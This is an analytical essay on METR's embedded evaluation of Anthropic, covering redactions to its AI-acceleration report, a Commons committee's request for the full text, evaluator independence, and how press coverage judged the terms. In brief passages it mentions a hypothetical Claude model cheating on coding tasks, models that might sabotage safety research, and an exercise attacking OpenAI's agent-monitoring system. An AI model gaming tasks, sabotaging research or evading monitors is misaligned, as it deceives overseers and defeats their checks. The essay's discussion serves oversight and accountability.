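White also pointed the committee to Amodei's proposals for AI safety legislation, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These proposals are in tension with the refusal. Legislators considering such a limit would want to know how fast AI is improving, how much of the improvement comes from AI itself, and whether anything is likely to slow it down. Anthropic had removed much of METR's best evidence on these points. It was asking legislators to act on METR's conclusions without letting them check the reasoning.

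### The request for a confidential copy

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title as White's, asking for a copy of the unredacted report "on a confidential basis" by 11 December. Anthropic had not published a reply by 5 December.

Byrne argued that the report raises issues of significant public interest, including how far AI systems may be contributing to their own improvement, and that Anthropic accepts the conclusions and their seriousness. His committee has a duty to scrutinise AI developers and needs evidence to judge the risks to the country. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still disclose it to the committee in confidence.

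Byrne wrote that the material could accelerate other developers "if disclosed publicly". White had written only that it could accelerate them, and had refused to give it to the committee at all. Byrne's version is a sensible reading, since MPs would be unlikely to accelerate other developers if they kept the material confidential. But White's reason for keeping the material from competitors does not explain why the committee should not see it.

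It is consistent to oppose publishing the redacted evidence but support showing it to a public body in confidence. If METR published its analysis of bottlenecks, for example, every competitor could learn which obstacles Anthropic had overcome. If Anthropic showed the analysis to the committee, eleven MPs and some of their staff would learn this, and competitors would learn it only if somebody leaked or stole the analysis.

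Giving Parliament the unredacted report would carry a real risk of disclosure. A Commons committee decides for itself whether to publish evidence it has received, so Anthropic would be relying on a promise of confidentiality that it could not enforce in court. An MP who read out a passage in the chamber could not be sued for it. Parliament would also have to protect the file from hackers, and Burnham had told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

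Anthropic could let MPs read the report without giving them a copy. In late 2017, MPs booked appointments in a supervised reading room to read the government's confidential analyses of how Brexit would affect different industries. Anthropic could do something similar at its London office, or let members read only the bottleneck analysis and the evidence on AI's share of the speed-up. Since the committee had said from the start that it would accept other forms of access, the risk of a leak is a weak reason for refusing all of them.

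Anthropic could make better arguments than White did. If it showed the report to one parliamentary committee, legislatures elsewhere would probably ask for the same, and each disclosure would increase the risk of a leak. Faisal reports that Anthropic had just listed on Nasdaq, so it also has to be careful with information that could move its share price, such as forecasts of how a future model will perform. And companies might show evaluators less if they expected politicians to read it later. This last argument is the most serious, because METR needs companies to be candid with it. The argument is weaker when the company decides what to hand over and on what conditions, which is all Byrne asked for.

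Byrne went further than his argument required when he wrote that Anthropic's reasoning "reinforces concerns" that AI companies are putting competition before public safety. Anthropic argues that speeding up other developers is itself a safety problem. This is a reasonably good argument against publication, but it does little to justify withholding the evidence from a committee that doesn't build AI models.

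### What MPs could do with the evidence

Even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and most MPs would struggle to judge whether an estimate of algorithmic progress was sound. The committee would need technical advisers whom Anthropic would also trust.

The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and already works with Anthropic, is the obvious source of expertise. It could read the full report and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. In a letter to Burnham that he quoted on 30 November, AISI said there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was "accelerating development", but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. It's unclear whether AISI had seen any of the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report.

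AISI would be a less independent reader than the committee in one respect, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In the written parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on 3 December that AISI has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before deployment. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. AISI may therefore be reluctant to tell Parliament that a company's redactions were unjustified.

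Confidential access would not satisfy Cotra, who wants scientists in general to be able to examine the evidence and argue about what it means. The public would still have to trust other people's reading of the evidence, but they could rely on a committee that Anthropic did not choose as well as on METR. If the MPs and their advisers read the bottleneck analysis and reported that it was thorough, readers would have a better reason to believe METR's finding than they have now. The MPs could also say if they thought Anthropic could safely have published half of the analysis.

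### The committee's power to obtain papers

Byrne did not threaten to compel Anthropic in his second letter. His committee does have formal powers, mainly under Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons, which allows departmental select committees to "send for persons, papers and records". This power extends beyond the government department a committee oversees, so a committee can order a private company to produce documents relevant to its work.

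Committees normally ask for a document first and use their formal power to order it only if that fails. The members must agree to make the order and have it served on a particular person or organisation, so a letter from the chair asking for a document is not an order.

The committee cannot punish anyone who disobeys. It can report the refusal to the House of Commons, which can find the person or company in contempt, meaning that they have obstructed its work. In practice the House can do little more than reprimand them. It can still imprison people in theory, but it last did so in the nineteenth century, and it last imposed a fine in 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and less than four months later he was the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

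An order also has no practical force against someone who stays outside the UK, as MPs found in 2018 when Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged a similar difficulty in its November report, because most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

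The 2018 committee eventually obtained internal Facebook documents. It learned that the founder of Six4Three, an American company that was suing Facebook, was visiting London and had access to documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee ordered him to produce them, and the Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, had the order delivered. He handed the documents over, and the committee published many of them the following month. MPs can therefore sometimes obtain an American company's papers if someone who has them is in the UK. The case also gives Anthropic a reason to worry about what a committee might do with documents it obtains.

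Anthropic has staff in Britain, so the committee could order White or the company's British business to produce the report. An order might achieve little if only people in America have access to the unredacted text. The committee could also call White to a hearing and ask about the redactions one by one. The inquiry is taking written evidence until 10 January 2027, so the committee has time to do this.

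The government could not order disclosure on the committee's behalf because the UK has no statutory framework for frontier AI safety. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among its ten gaps. The main pressure on Anthropic is therefore reputational. Anthropic calls for AI legislation and says it values its partnership with the British government, so a Commons debate about whether it was in contempt would be embarrassing.

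### Whether METR could hand over the report

METR wrote the assessment and presumably still has the full text, but the published terms don't give it permission to share that text with a government or legislature. METR's right to tell readers about redactions does not include sharing what Anthropic removed.

METR described Anthropic's right as covering non-public information "in this post", which leaves open what METR may share privately, but that would be a weak basis for sending a company's secrets to a foreign parliament. METR's own rules also limit who may see such material. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, which cover its nonpublic access and relationships with labs.

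Anthropic can certainly release the redacted material, and METR very probably cannot without Anthropic's consent. White wrote as if the decision were Anthropic's, and Byrne addressed his second request to Anthropic. The contract could contain an exception for public bodies, but neither organisation has publicly described one, and METR's work with AISI and the European AI Office does not amount to one.

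A legal order might change METR's position, because confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A Commons committee cannot enforce an order in California, where METR is based, although a committee of the US Congress could subpoena METR. If METR gave the report to the British committee voluntarily, parliamentary privilege would protect it from being sued in the UK over its evidence, but would not stop Anthropic from suing in California or ending METR's access.

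METR could still help the committee without revealing the redacted material. Under the terms Anthropic announced, METR may say whether it thinks redactions are justified. The committee could go through METR's table with METR's researchers and ask whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove each kind of evidence. METR might have to decline some questions, and it might say that the older agreement governing this assessment gave it no right to comment on the redactions. But its researchers have read the missing passages, and their answers could give Byrne much of the explanation he asked for on 27 November.

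## Influence on METR that needs no veto

Anthropic's announced terms would not let it stop METR's researchers from telling Byrne's committee that some of the redactions were unjustified. But the researchers would be criticising a company whose cooperation they need for their next assessment. An evaluator in that position may withhold criticism without being asked, and METR has admitted to a mild version of this.

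### METR's admission of restraint

In its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the pilot (including the option to leave silently) and smaller decisions. METR was fairly selective about which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

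Cutting weak claims is ordinary good editing, but it biases a report if equally weak flattering claims stay in. Suppose METR's staff had ten minor observations about a company, five flattering and five unflattering, and dropped only the unflattering ones. Nothing in the report would be false and the main conclusion would be the same, but readers would think better of the company than METR's staff did. METR didn't say that it treated flattering claims differently. But it mentioned the omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected its work, which suggests that it did so to some extent.

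The missing comparisons may be the greater loss. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on customers and job candidates rewarding the more careful company, which they can hardly do if an evaluator that has looked inside four companies avoids indicating which are more careful.

The admission is about an earlier pilot, and METR's November finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration was unflattering. But that finding was also well supported and central to the review, so it would have passed the standard METR described in May. An evaluator's unproven suspicion that one team was evasive would not pass, so METR will probably leave it out. That would often be right, because an unproven accusation is unfair to the people accused, but it also means readers never hear the suspicions of the outsiders who know the company best.

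### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges made a much harsher argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which is subtitled "No." Gyges argued that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic and has far too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay appeared on 16 September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the terms, so Gyges could not consider the lack of a veto or METR's right to criticise redactions. These terms would probably not have changed the verdict, because most of what METR got is publication rights, and Gyges complained that Anthropic had not given a real auditor enforceable powers "beyond publication rights".

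Gyges noted that METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, and doubted that even a handful of them worked on evaluations, but Anthropic has since admitted six METR employees. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can hire more.

Still, six people cannot keep track of what thousands of Anthropic employees are doing. They have to sample, as financial auditors do when they check only some of a company's transactions. Sampling can work well, but only if the auditor picks the sample. If the company can steer the evaluators towards some material and away from the rest, a small team will struggle to notice.

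Gyges considered the lack of independence the most serious objection and the lack of regulatory authority the least serious. The reverse order seems more convincing, because an evaluator who is friendly with the staff but can demand any document is in a better position than one who doesn't know the staff and can only request documents.

### Withdrawing or narrowing access

Anthropic could end METR's access altogether, but after Amodei's public commitment this would be embarrassing, and journalists would ask what METR had found. So a threat to do so would not be very credible, except perhaps over a finding that could harm Anthropic more than the embarrassment would.

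Narrowing access is easier because each refusal can look reasonable. Anthropic might say that a dataset is too sensitive or that a team is too busy before a launch. It could decline individual requests during the acceleration assessment, and it dropped the planned check on how it divides its compute.

Security would be an especially good reason, or excuse, for a company to limit METR's access. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could cite these incidents to keep its most valuable data from METR, and outsiders could not tell whether it was sincere.

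*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a promise that OpenAI only partly kept. After Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz thought they were good choices and was glad that OpenAI was doing this without being forced to, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. OpenAI may yet expand the programme, but for now the only penalty for falling short is criticism from people who remember the promise.

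METR's main protection against narrowing is that it can disclose the limits on its access, as it did with the compute check. But it can disclose only the refusals it knows about, and it won't ask for a dataset if it never learns that the dataset exists.

### Which people and records METR can reach

Anthropic should find it harder to hide a dataset from METR when the evaluators work inside the company. But the laptops belong to Anthropic, and companies can usually monitor their own equipment. If the evaluators write their notes on those laptops, Anthropic might be able to see which line of inquiry worries them before they have written a draft. It could then prepare its explanations or tidy up the evidence. METR could keep its notes on its own computers, but Anthropic would have a fair security objection to its secrets leaving the premises.

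Interviews raise a similar problem. METR held about fifteen for the acceleration assessment, in a company of thousands. An employee will say more if no manager is in the room and nobody at Anthropic will learn who said what. The second condition is hard to meet when Anthropic reads the draft before publication. If a report quotes a researcher saying that one stage of training has become dangerously hard to supervise, perhaps ten people could have said it, and their manager could probably guess who did. METR could paraphrase the remark or attribute it to "staff", but that would make it weaker evidence.

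Many of the people METR interviews presumably own Anthropic shares too. They can see, without a manager telling them, that an alarming quote in a METR report could cost them money. But quite a few of them probably joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some may be relieved to share their concerns with an outsider.

METR has some ways to counter selective evidence. It can ask several people the same question separately and compare their answers with the records. It can also ask to interview someone Anthropic did not suggest, and report a refusal. These methods take time, though, and METR's team is small.

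### The need to be invited back

In a comment on METR's post, a reader of the May report argued that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true of the pilot, and much of METR's work now takes place inside companies and requires their permission.

Anthropic's announcement requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial requirement fairly comfortably. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because its work inside Anthropic depends on Anthropic's offices, computers and continued goodwill. Any embedded evaluator would have the same difficulty unless a law guaranteed its access.

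So far, however, METR has not lost access because of its criticism. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and by August it was working inside Anthropic with more access than ever. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed METR up for its embedded assessments less than four weeks later.

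This is encouraging, but these are the criticisms METR decided to publish. METR would also have kept its access if it had softened a harsher criticism to protect that access. The companies could also fix most of these problems, and may have been grateful to learn of them. A report that delayed a profitable model by three months would be a much better test of whether METR gets invited back.

Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them. If Anthropic ended its arrangement, METR would still have OpenAI and perhaps others, so it can risk annoying one company. It would be in more trouble if the others took Anthropic's decision as a reason to avoid METR.

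### Friends, housemates and job offers

Gyges began the case against METR's independence by citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. In Gyges's view, METR employees at Anthropic would mostly be spending time with their friends, or their boss's friends.

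These ties could affect a report even if everyone acts in good faith. An evaluator may be a little too ready to believe a researcher who explains over dinner why an experiment looks worse than it is. It is also unpleasant to write that a friend's safety work is poor. Six months at neighbouring desks could create such ties even if METR had sent strangers.

The same ties make METR better at its job in some respects, because people tell more to someone they trust. Few people can judge evidence about frontier AI research, and many of them know each other. Evaluators with no connections to the industry probably could not tell when an explanation was wrong.

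Career prospects may influence METR researchers more than friendships do. Anthropic can offer them far more money than a nonprofit can, and a researcher who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company. The declined job offer on the acceleration team shows that this is a real possibility. It was sensible to have a colleague check the work of the person who received the offer, but that safeguard depends on staff telling METR about job conversations, and it doesn't cover someone who only plans to apply next year.

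METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". In the summary of its conflict of interest policy, it promises to mitigate or disclose conflicts, but doesn't mention a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company they have assessed. US law requires a bank's senior examiner to wait a year before working for that bank. METR could adopt a similar rule, though it might lose a few recruits.

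Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. METR could easily afford this with its $71 million in new commitments, and the review would be worth more than another promise. The firm would be good at finding investments, past jobs and family connections, but less good at finding friendships.

### Donations and free tokens

METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, so in this respect it is more independent than an ordinary auditor, whose clients pay its fees. Those fees are legal, contrary to Gyges's claim that someone whose supposedly independent auditor "got paid with the same money you did" would go to prison.

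Gyges argues that METR has indirect financial links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

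Even if the suspicion is right, it doesn't show that anyone wanted METR to go easy on Anthropic. Donors who want to reduce the risks of AI would normally want an evaluator to find those risks, whatever shares they own. METR also has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and could probably survive the loss of any one of them.

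METR's donation rule, as METR states it, bars donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it doesn't mention investors or former employees who still own shares. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR could at least state which of its larger donors own a stake in a company it assesses.

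The free tokens are a more direct benefit. Gyges argued that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's would fetch many millions of dollars if resold, though Gyges was sure METR would never do that. Whether this is a problem depends on how METR uses the tokens. When it tests Claude with tokens from Anthropic, it is like a food inspector who doesn't pay for the samples. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money.

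METR names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, so it doesn't depend on a single supplier. It could reduce the remaining dependence by buying the tokens it uses for its own engineering, or it could publish what each company's tokens would have cost so that readers could judge how much it depends on them. Readers could stop worrying if a company's tokens were worth one million dollars a year, but losing thirty million dollars' worth a year would hurt METR badly.

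### The comparison with bank examiners

Gyges objected particularly to Amodei's comparison of METR to bank supervisors, calling it "a malicious lie" and accusing METR of complicity for not correcting it.

The accusation against METR is unfair. METR had rejected a similar description of its early work with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has also repeatedly warned readers not to treat its pilots as robust oversight.

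Amodei's claim was narrower than Gyges thought. He compared only where METR's evaluators and bank examiners work, not the power they have over the companies they examine. But an examiner's place inside a bank is useful largely because the bank can't take it away. The table compares METR's position with that of federal examiners at an American national bank.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
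|---|---|---|
| Entry | The law requires regular examinations | Anthropic invites METR and can probably end the invitation |
| Records | Examiners may look into all the bank's affairs | Anthropic could decline individual requests in the 2026 acceleration assessment |
| Staff | Examiners may question officers and agents under oath | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Obstruction | A federal crime, with up to five years in prison | No equivalent offence |
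| Dangerous practices | The regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove executives | METR can criticise them publicly |
| Publication | Examination findings are mostly confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |

Gyges exaggerated slightly in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, since prosecutors and courts do that. But the threat is real, and it affects ordinary cases. When Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides its compute, METR could only tell its readers. A bank that refused to show an examiner how it divides its lending would be breaking the law, and its regulator could force it to hand over the figures.

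The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. This works tolerably well because a bank can't withhold the fee when it dislikes a finding. The free tokens METR receives would be less of a concern if Anthropic were required to provide them.

Examiners with legal powers are still open to softer kinds of influence. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them.

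METR's right to publish partly substitutes for these powers, and in one respect gives it an advantage over bank supervisors. Supervisors keep their findings secret partly because news that a bank is in trouble could lead depositors to withdraw their money all at once, causing it to fail. Anthropic has no depositors, so this reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a warning about its models. METR can make such a warning public at a stage when a bank examiner would still be raising the problem confidentially.

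But METR first has to find the problem, and for that it needs the powers in the first three rows of the table more than the power to fine. If Anthropic's December proposals to governments include a law that gives evaluators a right of entry and requires truthful answers to their questions, the company's comparison with banking will become much more accurate.

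## How coverage judged Anthropic's power to suppress findings

In October 2026, journalists could judge only the announced terms, and most focused on Anthropic's lack of a veto. After 5 November, they had METR's report, which was missing much of its best evidence, and several wrote mainly about what Anthropic had removed. Suppressing a finding could mean blocking the report, altering its conclusion, or withholding the evidence for it. The two sets of stories are largely about different forms of suppression, so they conflict less than they seem to.

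### October: no veto

The French technology site Clubic was the most emphatic. Boero's headline of 16 October said Anthropic would not be able to silence the six evaluators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), published the same day in eSecurity Planet, led with the access instead. Its summary said the access raised questions about independent oversight and transparency, but didn't mention the right to publish.

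Two other articles probably derive from a single TechCrunch report, so their agreement on the terms doesn't count as independent confirmation. Сизов's Ukrainian article uses TechCrunch's picture, links to five of its stories and appears to be a translation. Begeek's piece, published a day later, covers the same points in nearly the same order. It also calls Anthropic's surrender of the right to block reports the strongest point of the deal, and the comparison with bank examiners a little ambitious.

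EconoTimes opened by saying that Anthropic was widening access "while retaining authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings", and mentioned only later that Anthropic has no veto. The Japanese site jpjj.jp put the lack of a veto in its headline, but also stressed that Anthropic has the final say on what falls into a redaction category.

The table compares what these four articles told readers about the terms.

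| Article | Anthropic has no veto | Who decides what falls into a category | METR may say whether a redaction was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Сизов, 17 October | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Begeek, 18 October | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| EconoTimes, 20 October | Yes | Anthropic | Not stated |
| 春夏冬, 23 October | Yes | Anthropic | Yes |

The last two columns cover related terms, and some outlets reported only one of them. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic interprets the categories but not that METR may object in public, while Сизов and Begeek reported that METR may object but not that Anthropic interprets the categories.

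### What the Japanese article adds

春夏冬, working from Anthropic's announcement, explains that the company sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, which is the strictest kind of editorial check. Those in the middle tier don't, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly criticise. METR is in the top tier, with much greater access but the same publication rights as the middle tier, so it doesn't need approval either.

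Readers can't generalise from Boero's headline to all of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Begeek places SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can still stop it from publishing.

春夏冬 and Сизов disagree about what Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. Сизов lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples, while 春夏冬 says Anthropic doesn't share these with METR in the first place. 春夏冬 is probably right. Сизов's quotation from Anthropic ends before the examples begin, so Сизов could easily have attached them to the wrong sentence. 春夏冬 also relays a note from Anthropic explaining why it withholds information about architecture. Evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and Anthropic thinks it usually has little relevance to risk. If it is highly relevant, Anthropic can share it after explicit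 internal approval.

If 春夏冬 is right, the public knows even less about the redaction categories than Сизов's article suggests. 春夏冬 gives only one example, a passage that reproduces confidential intellectual property verbatim. Which account is right also affects what METR can say, because METR can tell readers that Anthropic was wrong to remove a paragraph METR has read, but it can hardly judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold a design document it has never seen. 春夏冬 says METR keeps the right to tell readers how much access it got.

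### Solaiman on repeatable tests

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She was talking about evaluation, not publication terms. EconoTimes took the remark from TechCrunch and put it in its subheading.

The remark still matters for redactions, because a company gains much less by removing a result from a report if outsiders can repeat the test and publish the result themselves. If METR found that a released Claude model cheats on a certain kind of coding task and Anthropic removed the example, other researchers could give the model similar tasks and publish their own examples. This would not always be easy, since Solaiman also said that assessing a model together with the software around it remains expensive and that the methods are still developing.

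Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's acceleration assessment in this way, so Anthropic's decisions about redactions matter more there than in ordinary model testing.

### November: the missing evidence

AP (2026) led with the pace of development. In the version Scripps News carried, the summary said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned redactions. The summary also did not mention that METR limited the finding to well-specified tasks, so the finding sounded broader than it was. AP did report Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions, which Brinsa repeated. The faster pace was probably the bigger news for most readers, but someone who saw only the headline and summary would not have known that much of the evidence was missing.

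Smaller outlets gave the redactions more prominence. Bot Mutiny put the estimate and the removal of "most of the key evidence" in the same headline. Radar Digital's *Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence* (Walker, 2026) said that Anthropic's restrictions kept the public from examining central data on the causes of the acceleration.

Commentators disagreed about how much Anthropic's power to suppress findings mattered. Brinsa wrote that "Anthropic kept control of the evidence" and that the public had received the verdict without it. He also worried that a model may already be helping to build its successor before outsiders know it exists. Mowshowitz gave "kudos to Anthropic" for allowing the investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

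This is a reasonable position if Anthropic would otherwise have refused. By November, though, Amodei had publicly promised access, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse, so METR might have been able to get the report with fewer redactions. Mowshowitz also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said Congress should want to see the full report.

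The House of Commons committee's request brought another round of stories in late November, some of which made the redactions sound more extensive than METR had. METR had written that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The Decoder shortened this to "most of the evidence". Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026), a French summary of The Decoder's article, described the report itself as mostly redacted, although the published version includes scores for unreleased models, a confidence interval and staff interviews.

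Le Fil IA argued that a report redacted to this extent can no longer be verified, and that independent audits will remain a public relations exercise as long as AI companies alone choose what evaluators may show. The site states that AI agents write its articles, a second model checks the sources, and no human reads the articles before publication. By that account, the argument is not a journalist's considered judgment, but it still deserves an answer.

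Faisal's article says METR warned that the pace could accelerate further by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had not redacted either number. METR gave them as plausible values for the acceleration that had already happened, so the article seems to have turned a statement of uncertainty into a forecast.

### Blocking a report

Anthropic's statement, quoted by Сизов, confirms that the October headlines were right about the veto. The critics in November were describing what Anthropic had removed from a report that METR had published, not accusing Anthropic of blocking one.

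Anthropic could control the evidence, as Brinsa says, and still be unable to silence METR, as Boero says, so the later coverage doesn't show that the October coverage was naive. Gyges's verdict that METR is no meaningful check doesn't contradict Boero either, since it came before the terms and rested mainly on other grounds.

The lack of a veto was new, and some readers may have given Anthropic credit for it too early. 春夏冬 pointed out that METR's 20 October review had come out under the older terms, so it couldn't show that the new ones protected criticism.

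### Altering a conclusion

The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions. METR wrote that it could share its conclusions freely, and the companion review of the August Risk Report included METR's unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold.

Le Fil IA's premise is mostly right, since Anthropic does decide what it may redact, but its charge of public relations is hard to reconcile with METR's criticisms and its disclosure of the redactions. An exercise designed only to make Anthropic look good would have left out both the criticisms and the disclosure, which let Byrne's committee know there was redacted material to ask for.

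Anthropic did redact some intermediate findings. EconoTimes had written about redactions to "findings" two weeks before anyone outside could see an example, and its description proved fair. Boero's summary, that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto, holds only for their overall conclusions.

### Withholding the evidence

Criticism on this ground has by far the best support in the primary texts, since METR and White both confirm that Anthropic withheld evidence.

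Walker's is the most accurate of the November assessments because it singles out the causes of the acceleration, for which the least evidence was published. Brinsa's claim that the public got the verdict without the evidence is fair about the causes but too strong about the acceleration itself. Le Fil IA's claim that nobody can verify the report is also too strong, since a statistician could still dispute METR's choice of models or how it fitted the trend.

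Calling the redactions commercial secrecy, as McCandlish did, doesn't refute the claim that Anthropic withheld evidence. It gives a reason for doing so.

"Suppression" often implies that a company hid evidence because it was damaging. The primary texts don't establish that Anthropic did this for the acceleration assessment, and METR didn't accuse it of doing so. Coverage that said Anthropic had redacted, removed or restricted evidence was better supported than any that implied a motive.

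Anthropic's August Risk Report is a clearer example of missing evidence making the public picture look better. According to 春夏冬, the private version included real examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested. In its 20 October review, METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed from the report.

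This doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the examples because they were unflattering. But METR, which had seen both versions, told readers which way the missing evidence pointed and what it thought Anthropic should release. A similar list for the acceleration assessment would help readers tell a justified trade secret from evidence they ought to have.
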